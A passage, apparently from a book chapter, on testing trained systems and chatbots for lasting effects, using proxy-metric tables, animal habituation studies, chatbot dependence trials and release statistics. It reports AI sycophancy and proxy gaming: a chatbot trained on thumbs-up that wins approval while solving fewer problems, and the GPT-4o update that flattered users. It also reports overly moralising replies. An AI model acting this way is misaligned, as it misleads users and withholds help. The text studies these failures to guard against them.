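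The operator should test all the checkpoints at the same time and assign receivers to them at random. Bond and Kamil's jays became better at finding moths from one lineage to the next, even though the researchers gave them 30 days with the original moths between runs. If a company tested one checkpoint in March and the next in April, a similar change in its users could look like an effect of training.

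The operator plots each checkpoint's trained response and intended effect against *d* or the amount of training. The table gives invented results for a chatbot trained on approval, with 5,000 new users at each checkpoint.

| *d* | Thumbs-up | Problem still solved a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 2 | 49% | 66% |
| 3 | 53% | 66% |
| 4 | 57% | 63% |

Both measures improve up to *d* = 2. Between 2 and 3, thumbs-up rise by 4 points and the share of solved problems stays the same. By *d* = 4, thumbs-up are at their highest, but the chatbot solves fewer problems. An operator who looked only at thumbs-up would release the last checkpoint, although the one at *d* = 2 is better for users.

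The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1 percentage point, so the operator can't be sure whether checkpoint 2 or 3 is better. The earlier one is the safer choice, because further training adds opportunities for side effects without a demonstrable benefit. The operator should also plot the side effects, and stop sooner if one of them crosses a limit set in advance. A flattening curve is reason enough to stop, because waiting for it to fall means exposing people to a system that is getting worse.

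If even the first checkpoint gets more thumbs-up without solving more problems, thumbs-up was probably a poor proxy from the start, and stopping training earlier will not help. The operator then needs to train on a different response, perhaps a user's report a week later that the problem is still solved. But once the system trains on that report, the operator can no longer use it as a held-out measure and has to find another.

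Choosing the checkpoint with the best result also introduces selection bias. If the four trained checkpoints were equally good, the top one would look about 0.7 points better than it was, on average, just by luck. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints, and when the operator reuses the same users and measure after every round of training. The operator should therefore set aside a final group of receivers, and ideally one further outcome, and use them only once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model.

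## Following the effect through repeated exposure

A system may work well on new receivers but lose its effect after a month of daily exposure. Harm can also take weeks to appear, as when people become dependent on a companion app. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the same receivers and work out why their responses change.

### Why responses change with repetition

A common reason for a decline is habituation, which Cheney and Seyfarth used to find out which calls vervets treat as alike. In 2007, scientists who study habituation in many species met to revise a list of its characteristics that had stood for almost 40 years. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) changed little of substance but added a tenth characteristic. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) applies the list to rewards such as food and praise. The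 characteristics below matter most for a trial.

| Characteristic of habituation | Consequence for a trial |
|---|---|
| The response declines towards a steady level | The average effect depends on how long the trial lasts |
| It recovers at least partly after a rest | A trial with gaps can overstate the effect of continuous use |
| It declines faster when the signal comes more often | Hourly messages are a poor guide to weekly ones |
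| It declines faster when the signal is weak | A system trained to keep responses up may learn to send more intense signals |
| The decline is partly specific to the signal | A new version may revive the response for a while |
| Exposure can still have an effect after the response has levelled off | Repeating a signal that nobody answers can delay recovery |

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reports that habituation can also depend on where it happened. Birds that ignore a loudspeaker in one clearing may respond to it in another, so the operator should test a signal in the places where it will be used.

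In sensitisation, by contrast, repetition makes the receiver respond more strongly. This can happen at the same time as habituation. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the 2009 list as saying that a response may therefore rise before it declines. A three-day trial might record only the rise.

Fatigue is easier to recognise, since a tired bird also responds weakly to other signals.

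A receiver may also learn that a signal is false. Someone who opens ten "urgent" messages that turn out not to be urgent may then ignore an honest warning in completely different words, much as the vervets ignored one monkey's chutter calls after its misleading wrr calls. To test for this, the operator could send two groups the same number of "urgent" messages, with half of them truly urgent for the first group and none for the second. If only the second group stops responding, the cause is the false alarms, not the repetition.

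### Deterrents and lures in the field

Gillnets in the Gulf of Maine killed an average of 2,100 harbour porpoises a year between 1992 and 1996. Pingers, small devices that emit regular pulses of sound, had reduced these deaths in an earlier experiment, but nobody knew whether the effect would last. To find out, Cox, Read and colleagues moored a pinger off Grand Manan Island in Canada and tracked passing porpoises from a cliff (*Will harbour porpoises (Phocoena phocoena) habituate to pingers?*, 2001). They left the pinger silent for two weeks, then switched it on for four weeks, off for nearly four, and on again.

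They fitted the porpoises' closest approach to the pinger with the curve

distance = *b*₀ + *b*₁e^(−*b*₂*t*)

where *b*₀ is the average distance with the pinger off, *b*₁ is the initial displacement, *b*₂ is the rate at which it fades, and *t* is the number of days since the pinger came on. The porpoises initially kept 208 metres further away, but half of that displacement had gone within four days. On this curve, only about 37 metres would remain after ten days. In a separate analysis of the first trial, the share of groups that came within 125 metres fell from 30% to zero when the pinger came on, and returned to 30% after 10 or 11 days.

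The researchers changed the batteries every week, so a weakening sound does not explain the decline. But they could not recognise individual porpoises, and the same pattern could arise if the shyest ones left the area and the bolder ones stayed. They also made few observations just after switching the pinger on, so the figure of 208 metres is imprecise. The second trial showed a similar pattern, as one would expect if the response had recovered during the rest, but bad weather cut the trial short.

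How long a deterrent keeps working may depend on why it works. Cox and colleagues reasoned that porpoises would probably get used to a noise that was merely unpleasant, but might keep heeding one that alerted them to a dangerous barrier. If the pinger alerted them, they might use their sonar more when it was on. But a detector on the mooring recorded an average of 82 clicks per half hour with the pinger on and 516 with it off. This counts against the idea that pingers prompt porpoises to check for nets, although the detector may have missed clicks from porpoises that had moved out of its range.

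Pingers may still save porpoises that are used to the sound, because those porpoises may still keep far enough away from nets. Distance from a mooring is only a proxy for deaths in nets, so Cox and colleagues recommended that fisheries keep counting deaths. A different pinger off Cornwall kept its effect for months, but it alternated between active and silent periods, which may have given the porpoises' response time to recover.

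A deterrent can also work on the wrong animal. Fish farms use loud devices to keep seals away from their stock. *Simulated seal scarer sounds scare porpoises, but not seals* reports that similar sounds did not deter seals in the summer of 2015, but porpoises avoided them in seven of the ten trials in which observers could properly judge their response. *Wild harbour porpoises startle and flee at low received levels* adds that nobody has conclusively shown that such devices protect fish farms in the long run. It is also unclear whether porpoises near the farms have got used to the noise or abandoned the area. An operator who logged only how often porpoises fled would see a decline in both cases.

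Lures have a similar problem. When conservationists move birds to a new site, the birds often leave. In *Does 'acoustic anchoring' reduce post-translocation dispersal of North Island robins?*, Bradley, Ninnes and colleagues (2011) tested whether recorded song would keep them there. They released 60 robins at two sites in New Zealand. For nine days, they played robin song from four loudspeakers for four hours every morning at one site, and set up the same conditions without the song at the other. They monitored both sites during those nine days and for nine days afterwards.

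| | Song | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Robins that approached | 6 (3 of them female) | 3 (all male) |
| Days with a robin present, out of 18 | 14 | 5 |

Most of the robins left both release areas, and radio tracking of five birds gave no sign that the song had reduced dispersal. An operator who counted only visits could have missed this, because individual birds returned to the loudspeakers repeatedly and some visited after the song had stopped. Bradley and colleagues concluded that any effect on dispersal was temporary. With five tracked birds and one site of each kind, they could not rule out a modest benefit, and even the difference in visits might be due to differences between the sites.

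Sometimes there are too few receivers to tell whether a lure has lost its effect. At Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, the number of southwestern willow flycatchers peaked at 42 in 2004 and then declined. Biologists began broadcasting flycatcher song there in 2018 because song had helped other subspecies recolonise meadows in the Sierra Nevada, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). They repeated the broadcasts every year, but in 2024 USGS recorded only one resident bird, a female whose three nesting attempts all failed. The song may be a poor lure for this subspecies, or too few birds may have been left to hear it.

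### How a two-week test overstates a fading effect

Suppose that a chatbot's new greeting raises the number of replies by 10% on the first day, and that this lift decays towards a lasting 2% with a time constant of seven days. The time constant is how long the temporary part takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. After *t* days, the lift in per cent is

*L*(*t*) = 2 + 8e^(−*t*/7)

and its average over a test of *T* days is

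2 + 8 × (7/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/7))

For a two-week test this comes to 2 + 4 × 0.865, or about 5.5%. An operator who expected that figure to persist would overestimate the lasting effect almost threefold. The 8 points that disappear are a novelty effect, which occurs only because the signal is new to receivers.

| Length of test | Average lift | Lift at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.1% | 4.9% |
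| 14 days | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 28 days | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 90 days | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The lift at the end is a better guide than the average, but it is noisier because it uses less of the data. Fitting a curve to the first two weeks to predict the later lift is risky. A lift that decayed from 10% towards zero, with a time constant of 12 days, would also be 3.1% on day 14. The two curves are never more than 0.7 percentage points apart during those two weeks, and most trials could not distinguish them. By day 60, the lift that decays towards zero is almost gone, while the other is 2%.

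Short tests can also underestimate an effect. Regular users often dislike a redesigned app until they have learned where everything is, so its results may be worst in the first week.

### Separating lasting change from novelty

The lift can shrink for reasons other than receivers getting used to the signal. For example, the new greeting might be less useful at Christmas. A comparison group on the old system accounts for people writing fewer messages over Christmas, but not for a seasonal change in the greeting's effect.

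Staggered starts separate these explanations. The operator randomly assigns some users to start in week 1, some in week 3, some in week 5, and some not at all. On the first day of week 5, the first three groups have had four weeks, two weeks and no previous exposure. If exposure alone explains the decline in the example, their lifts over the group that never starts will be 2.1%, 3.1% and 10%. If the season explains it, all three lifts will be low.

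The operator can also split the total effect into two parts. Let *Y*(today, before) be the average response of people who get one system today and have had one system, perhaps a different one, until now. Then

*Y*(new, new) − *Y*(old, old) = [*Y*(new, new) − *Y*(new, old)] + [*Y*(new, old) − *Y*(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of past exposure to the new system, and the second is the new system's effect on people using it for the first time. In the example, after 28 days the first bracket is about −7.9 points and the second is 10 points, which add up to the lift of 2.1%.

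The operator measures the first bracket by ending the comparison, giving everyone the new system, and looking at the first day's responses, before the newcomers get used to it. Giving everyone the old system instead also isolates the effect of past exposure, but it can miss habituation, because users who are bored with the new greeting may respond normally to the old one. Returning to the old system is better for detecting broader changes, such as a loss of trust in the company.

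Both comparisons must include the people who quit. The operator should therefore keep surveying everyone originally assigned to each group until some weeks after exposure ends.

### What people learn about advertisements

Google faced this problem with the advertisements beside its search results. People who keep seeing poor advertisements may learn to ignore them all, which the company calls ads blindness, while people who see good ones may become more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why ordinary tests miss this learning. The learned change is usually much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the advertisements, and the immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so it changed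 the experiment instead.

Its first solution was a post-period, in which both groups saw the same advertisements after a treatment that typically lasted about three months. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before. The drawback was that the team learned nothing until the treatment was over.

The second solution gave results every day. Each day, the researchers drew a new random group from a large pool of users who normally saw the old system, and showed that group the new system for a single day. They compared this group with users who had seen the new system all along. Since both groups saw the same system that day, the difference between them measured what users had learned from the longer exposure.

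Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had been seeing. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business. A short test might have favoured more advertisements, because it would have counted the extra clicks before people learned to ignore them.

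These experiments tracked browser cookies rather than people, so someone who deletes cookies or switches phones appears in the data as a new user, and the people whose cookies survive for three months may be unusual. The team checked for such biases, for example by confirming that larger changes to the advertisements produced more learning, so its main finding is fairly secure. But the studies do not establish whether people were better off for clicking.

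A chatbot company could copy the daily comparison, but users who are suddenly switched to a different chatbot personality for a day may respond to the switch itself. The company should therefore also switch some users between two versions that differ only trivially. Researchers cannot reassign birds every morning, but they can play the signal to a second colony that has never heard it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

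In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

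By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every condition included a chatbot, so these changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started from similar scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. This is a warning sign, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

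People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who chatted for equally long by text. But voice users spent more time chatting, at 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. If the extra time does harm, comparing people with equal times leaves that harm out. An operator choosing between voice and text needs to compare everyone assigned to each, however long they chatted.

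Usage hardly changed over the four weeks, but the trial required people to talk to the chatbot, so steady usage is little evidence of whether they still wanted to. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any rise before then.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how relationship-seeking an AI model was, the feature that might cause dependence. They did this by changing the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, at five doses from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving it unaltered. At the high end, the model was warm and humorous, talked about itself and claimed to have its own experiences. At the low end, it was cold and formal.

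In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

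| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking AI |

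As the month went on, people liked the relationship-seeking AI less, finding it a little less engaging, but they grew more attached to it and sadder about parting from it. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points compared with the relationship-avoiding group. A single conversation had no significant effect on this a month later.

The shrinking gap in engagement is only partly due to habituation. Ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points a session, but ratings of the relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people growing to like the latter more. Companies that choose between chatbots based on first impressions would miss this.

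Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end as much as a steadily growing attachment. At the end, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice those found after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study.

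Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it had gone up or down, and 23% liked it less while wanting it more. That percentage alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would land in that group by chance if both trends were pure noise. The randomised comparison is more convincing. The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking AI, with about one extra case for every 23 people exposed, or one for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics.

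Engagement and attachment both peaked at a dose of +0.5, not at the strongest dose, so an operator who tested only the two extremes would have missed the peak. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about +0.28.

A month of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a substantial average benefit or harm within four weeks, but not serious harm to a few people or effects that take longer. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD), though comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that they missed a benefit rather than got worse.

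Four weeks is a short time to form or lose a habit. A sensible minimum for studying a companion app would be two months, the length of the feed comparison that Northwestern University described, but even that could miss a dependence that takes six months to develop.

### Telling a met need from a lost effect

Suppose a chatbot helps people with insomnia. Some users open it less each week, and others open it every night. The operator can't tell whether either pattern is good or bad without also knowing how those users are sleeping.

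| | Sleeping better | Sleeping no better |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls | The need may have been met | The chatbot has probably lost its effect, or never had one |
| Use stays steady | The chatbot may still be helping | The user may be dependent on it, or still hoping it will work |

Researchers have the same difficulty with rewards. In some experiments, people responded less to praise during a task if the experimenter had praised them beforehand. An older explanation was that the earlier praise had satisfied a need for approval. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that people had habituated to praise, but accept that the experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

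They recommend changing the reward after the response has fallen. If the response revives, habituation was at least part of the reason for the fall. But a revival does not prove that the receiver still needs anything. People who have stopped eating one food will often start again when offered another, and a cheerful new notification might bring back a user who has slept well for weeks. The operator should measure sleep directly and not count the revived use as a success.

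For steady use, the operator can instead ask for volunteers among the nightly users and randomly assign half of them to stop for four weeks. If the group that stops sleeps worse for a few nights and then as well as the other group, they probably found the chatbot hard to give up but no longer needed it. If they sleep worse for all four weeks, it was probably still helping. Users in crisis should not take part, and anyone who stops should be free to start again at any time. The results should still include those who return early, because the test is meant to identify the people who find it hardest to stop.

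## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release the system

Operators usually have to decide whether to release a system before they have all of this evidence, and the results they do have may conflict. OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI tested it on stored prompts, with generally good results. It then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reaction, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*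 (2025).

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. Users would probably have liked the update whether or not it helped them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists helping users make decisions among the chatbot's goals, but none of the checks OpenAI describes measured whether people made better decisions after using the update. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company had not explicitly asked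 the expert testers to look for it.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease, because the company has not said how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their unease was at least a good reason to run a longer trial.

OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, like the flattery and certainty in the dental messages.

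The company then announced new rules. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up. But the new rules don't specify how bad a result has to be to block a launch.

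### What developers now test before release

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests. The term covers signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated model's replies as following the company's guidelines, up from 50%. But clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether replies to sensitive conversations were desirable, so a high score doesn't mean that most clinicians would approve of nearly every reply.

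OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report, states that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced. It did worse in both the difficult stored conversations and early A/B tests, although the A/B result was uncertain. OpenAI released the model anyway and continued to measure the problem. It later reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on the stored conversations.

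OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports two tests of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. In one, the model talked to simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. In the other, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Both tests suggested an improvement, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that measurements after the release showed a change in the opposite direction.

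| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to simulated users | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Bad replies per 100,000, estimated before release | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Bad replies per 100,000, measured in real use | 12.6 | 32.1 |

The researchers had also finalized a revised forecast of 10.6 per 100,000 after the launch but before looking at the results. The actual rate was three times as high.

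Replaying real conversations is better than using only difficult prompts. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of another kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

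Nobody has established why the forecast for emotional reliance failed. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. The method also replaces a single reply, so it could miss an attachment that builds over a conversation, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The users may have changed too. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from March, and in between OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). If people who were attached to GPT-4o moved to the newer models, some of the increase would have happened even without GPT-5.4.

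Reducing one fault can coincide with an increase in its opposite. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in these responses.

Nearly all of these tests score the chatbot's replies, not their effects on users. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores on emotional reliance in tests of how the model treats under-18s, but these scores show only that more of its replies met the company's standards. A teenager could become dependent on a chatbot through a thousand replies that are each acceptable. To find out whether this happens, the developer would have to follow users for weeks, as Kirk and colleagues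 did.

### What each combination of results permits

An operator can decide before a trial what each pattern of results will allow. In the table, an effect is "up" if its whole confidence interval lies above the smallest improvement worth having, and "flat" if the whole interval lies below that improvement but does not indicate harm. The first row also requires that no serious side effect exceed its limit.

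| Result | Decision | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Response up, intended effect up | Release | Expand in steps and keep a comparison group |
| Response up, intended effect flat | Rejection | Look for a better proxy to train on |
| Response up, intended effect unmeasured or uncertain | Further testing | Run a larger or longer trial of the intended effect |
| Intended effect up, harm in a subgroup | Limited release, or rejection if the subgroup can't be protected | Exclude the subgroup and check that the exclusion works |
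| Intended effect up, cause unknown | Limited release | Use the tested version only, on receivers like those in the trial |

The GPT-4o update belongs in the third row. Its users' approval justified a longer trial, but not a release to everyone.

A flat effect is a reason to reject a system even if the system does no harm. More frequent use takes up people's time, and a system that gets more responses without doing more good may have begun to exploit something, as the chatbot trained on hearts did with its farewells. An operator could still release the system for another reason, such as lower cost, after showing that it is not materially worse than the old one.

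Limited release protects a subgroup only if the operator can recognise its members. Suppose a sleep chatbot helps most people but makes users with bipolar disorder worse, and a screening questionnaire identifies 80% of them. If the harm is a few restless nights, the operator might accept exposing the other 20% and warn everyone. If it is a manic episode, the operator should reject the system until the screening or the chatbot improves. An average benefit isn't enough on its own to justify release, because the people who benefit are not the ones who are harmed.

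When an operator doesn't know why a signal works, it has evidence only about the version it tested. If a set of generated calls brought terns to breed on six islands, a conservation group could reasonably play the same calls on a similar seventh island. It should run another trial before shortening the calls or using them for another species, because it doesn't know which feature the terns responded to.

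### Showing that a harm is small enough

A trial may find no significant harm only because it was too small to detect any. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring the operator to show that the new system is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

Suppose a company decides, before testing a new version of its companion chatbot, that it will accept an increase in average loneliness of less than 0.05 standard deviations. It gives one group the new version and keeps another on the old one. The new version raises return visits by 8% and average loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for loneliness runs from a decrease of 0.03 to an increase of 0.07. The interval includes zero, so the increase is not statistically significant, but the new version still fails because the interval also includes increases above 0.05.

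With *n* people in each group, an estimated worsening of *d* and a margin of *M*, the new version passes if

*d* + 1.96 × √(2/*n*) < *M*

The interval in the example corresponds to about 3,070 people per group. The table shows what would happen to the same estimate in trials of other sizes.

| People per group | 95% interval for the worsening | Ordinary significance test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
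| 100 | −0.26 to 0.30 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 3,070 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 10,000 | −0.008 to 0.048 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 100,000 | 0.011 to 0.029 | Significantly worse | Passes |

A company that treats "no significant difference" as safe can get that result by running a tiny trial. A tiny trial almost always fails a non-inferiority test, so using that test gives the company a reason to recruit enough people. In the last row, the new version almost certainly makes people slightly lonelier, but by less than the company had agreed to accept. The company should then report this harm and weigh it against the benefits, without counting more return visits as a benefit in themselves.

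With the same estimate, the company would need just over 8,500 people per group to pass. It should plan for more because the estimate will vary from trial to trial. If the true worsening is 0.02, a trial of that size would pass only about half the time, and the company would need about 17,400 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If there is no true difference, about 6,300 per group would be enough for an 80% chance.

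The margin should depend on how much harm is tolerable, not on how many people the company can afford to recruit. Suppose loneliness follows a normal distribution and the loneliest 5% of users are in serious difficulty. If everyone became 0.05 standard deviations lonelier, the share in serious difficulty would rise to about 5.5%, or roughly 5,400 more people per million users. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin and a larger trial.

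Subgroups need enough people too. If 2% of users are in crisis, a group of 3,070 would contain about 61 of them, and the interval for their loneliness would be about ±0.35. The company could recruit more of them under a clinician's supervision, or exclude them from the release until it has better evidence.

A harmful new chatbot can also pass a non-inferiority trial if the people assigned to it hardly use it, because the two groups will then have similar results. The company should check that people used the chatbot about as much as they would in ordinary life. If the new version must pass on every side effect, testing more of them does not make a harmful version more likely to pass, but it does make a harmless one more likely to fail.

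Developers' published reports often rely on the ordinary significance test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that August's updates, describes a new model as performing "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to its predecessor on most kinds of disallowed content. In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, the new model's share of acceptable replies fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI still released it, noting that bad replies had not increased in trials with live users, and said it would investigate the disparity.

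The live trials may well be the better guide, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI does not report how large an increase those trials could have missed, and it had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that A/B tests of such rare replies have "wide error bars". If 10 in 100,000 replies are bad, a trial with 100,000 replies per group would miss a doubling of that rate more than half the time.

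OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from the previous month, used a looser threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. This is sensible for side effects because it makes a real increase easier to notice, though it also causes more false alarms. The test still doesn't show that the categories without a significant change stayed the same.

An operator should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor, because small harms can add up. If each of ten updates makes people 0.04 standard deviations lonelier than the one before, every update could pass and the last version would still be 0.4 standard deviations worse than the original. The choice of version can also change the result. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, did worse on emotional reliance than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 but better than the August one. The reference version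 must itself be acceptable. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to an earlier version, but Silberling reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the operator can keep a random sample of receivers on the old system, called a holdback group, and compare later effects in the two groups. A holdback group would have helped to explain the figures for GPT-5.4. If some users had stayed on GPT-5.2 through March and their rate of bad replies had also risen, the cause would probably have been a change in ChatGPT's users or in how they used it. If only the GPT-5.4 users' rate had risen, the cause would have been the new model.

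The held-back group can be a small share of users. Suppose the companion chatbot company gets survey answers each month from 10,000 held-back users and 100,000 users of the new version. The standard error of the difference in loneliness is then about 0.01 standard deviations, which is precise enough to check a margin of 0.05. If only a fifth of users answer, the company has to hold back about 50,000, and it should check whether one group is more likely to answer than the other.

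People kept on the old system for comparison lose out if the new one is better. The operator should not withhold a fix for a known danger from them, and should end the comparison once the question is answered. But the comparison should last long enough for the novelty to wear off and for slow harms such as dependence to appear.

The monthly checks should use held-out measures, including one of the intended effect, and the operator should write down beforehand what will trigger action. The company might stop admitting new users if the estimated worsening in loneliness exceeds 0.05, and return everyone to the old version if the next month's survey confirms it. With the sample sizes above, each check would detect a true worsening of 0.07 about 97% of the time, and a harmless version would almost never trigger action. As in a trial, the operator should pause the system after a single very serious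 harm, without waiting for a survey.

The operator has to be able to withdraw the system in practice. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update within hours by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, which gave it time to restore the old model safely. Anthropic also used system-prompt updates to fix most of the decline it had found in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Such changes are useful in an emergency, but they create a new configuration that the operator also needs to test. People may be attached to the version being withdrawn, so the operator should warn them beforehand unless there is an emergency.

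After retraining, the operator should repeat the main tests on the final combined version, even if each change passed separately. It should also measure the old and new versions with the same grader. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release because it had changed its simulation pipeline in the meantime. A holdback group, which stays on the old version, avoids part of this problem because the operator can apply any new measure to both versions at once.

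### Whether slow trials can keep up with frequent updates

Developers can object that they update their systems too often for long trials to be practical. By April 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. An eight-week trial before each would have taken up most of the time between them. Delay can also harm users. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult prompts, and each week of testing would have kept people on the less accurate model a week longer.

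Staged release answers much of this objection. The operator gives the update to 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, then everyone, and the trial continues through the early stages. OpenAI recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update within about two days of completing the release, but by then the update was available to all 500 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. At 1%, the same problem would have reached about 5 million people, which is still a lot, so the first stage should often be smaller.

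Each stage of the release has to last long enough for the harm to appear. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and was due to reach ChatGPT's paying users within days. A few days may be enough to notice blatant flattery or a technical fault, but not a gradual loss of contact with friends. The early users should also be a random sample. Organisations and paying subscribers differ from everyone else, so comparing them with the remaining users would not isolate the effect of the model.

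For harms that take months to appear, the operator can run one long comparison across several updates. Every quarter, it could randomly choose a new group of users to skip all non-essential updates for three months. If users who got the updates became lonelier than that group, the operator would know that something in that quarter's updates was harmful, though not which update. It could then test the most likely causes separately. This is less precise than a trial of each update, but it does not delay any of them.

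The operator could run longer trials before release only for riskier updates, such as those that change the reward or the chatbot's personality or memory. But it may misjudge which updates are risky, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. The quarterly comparison should therefore cover all updates, including those that seem minor.

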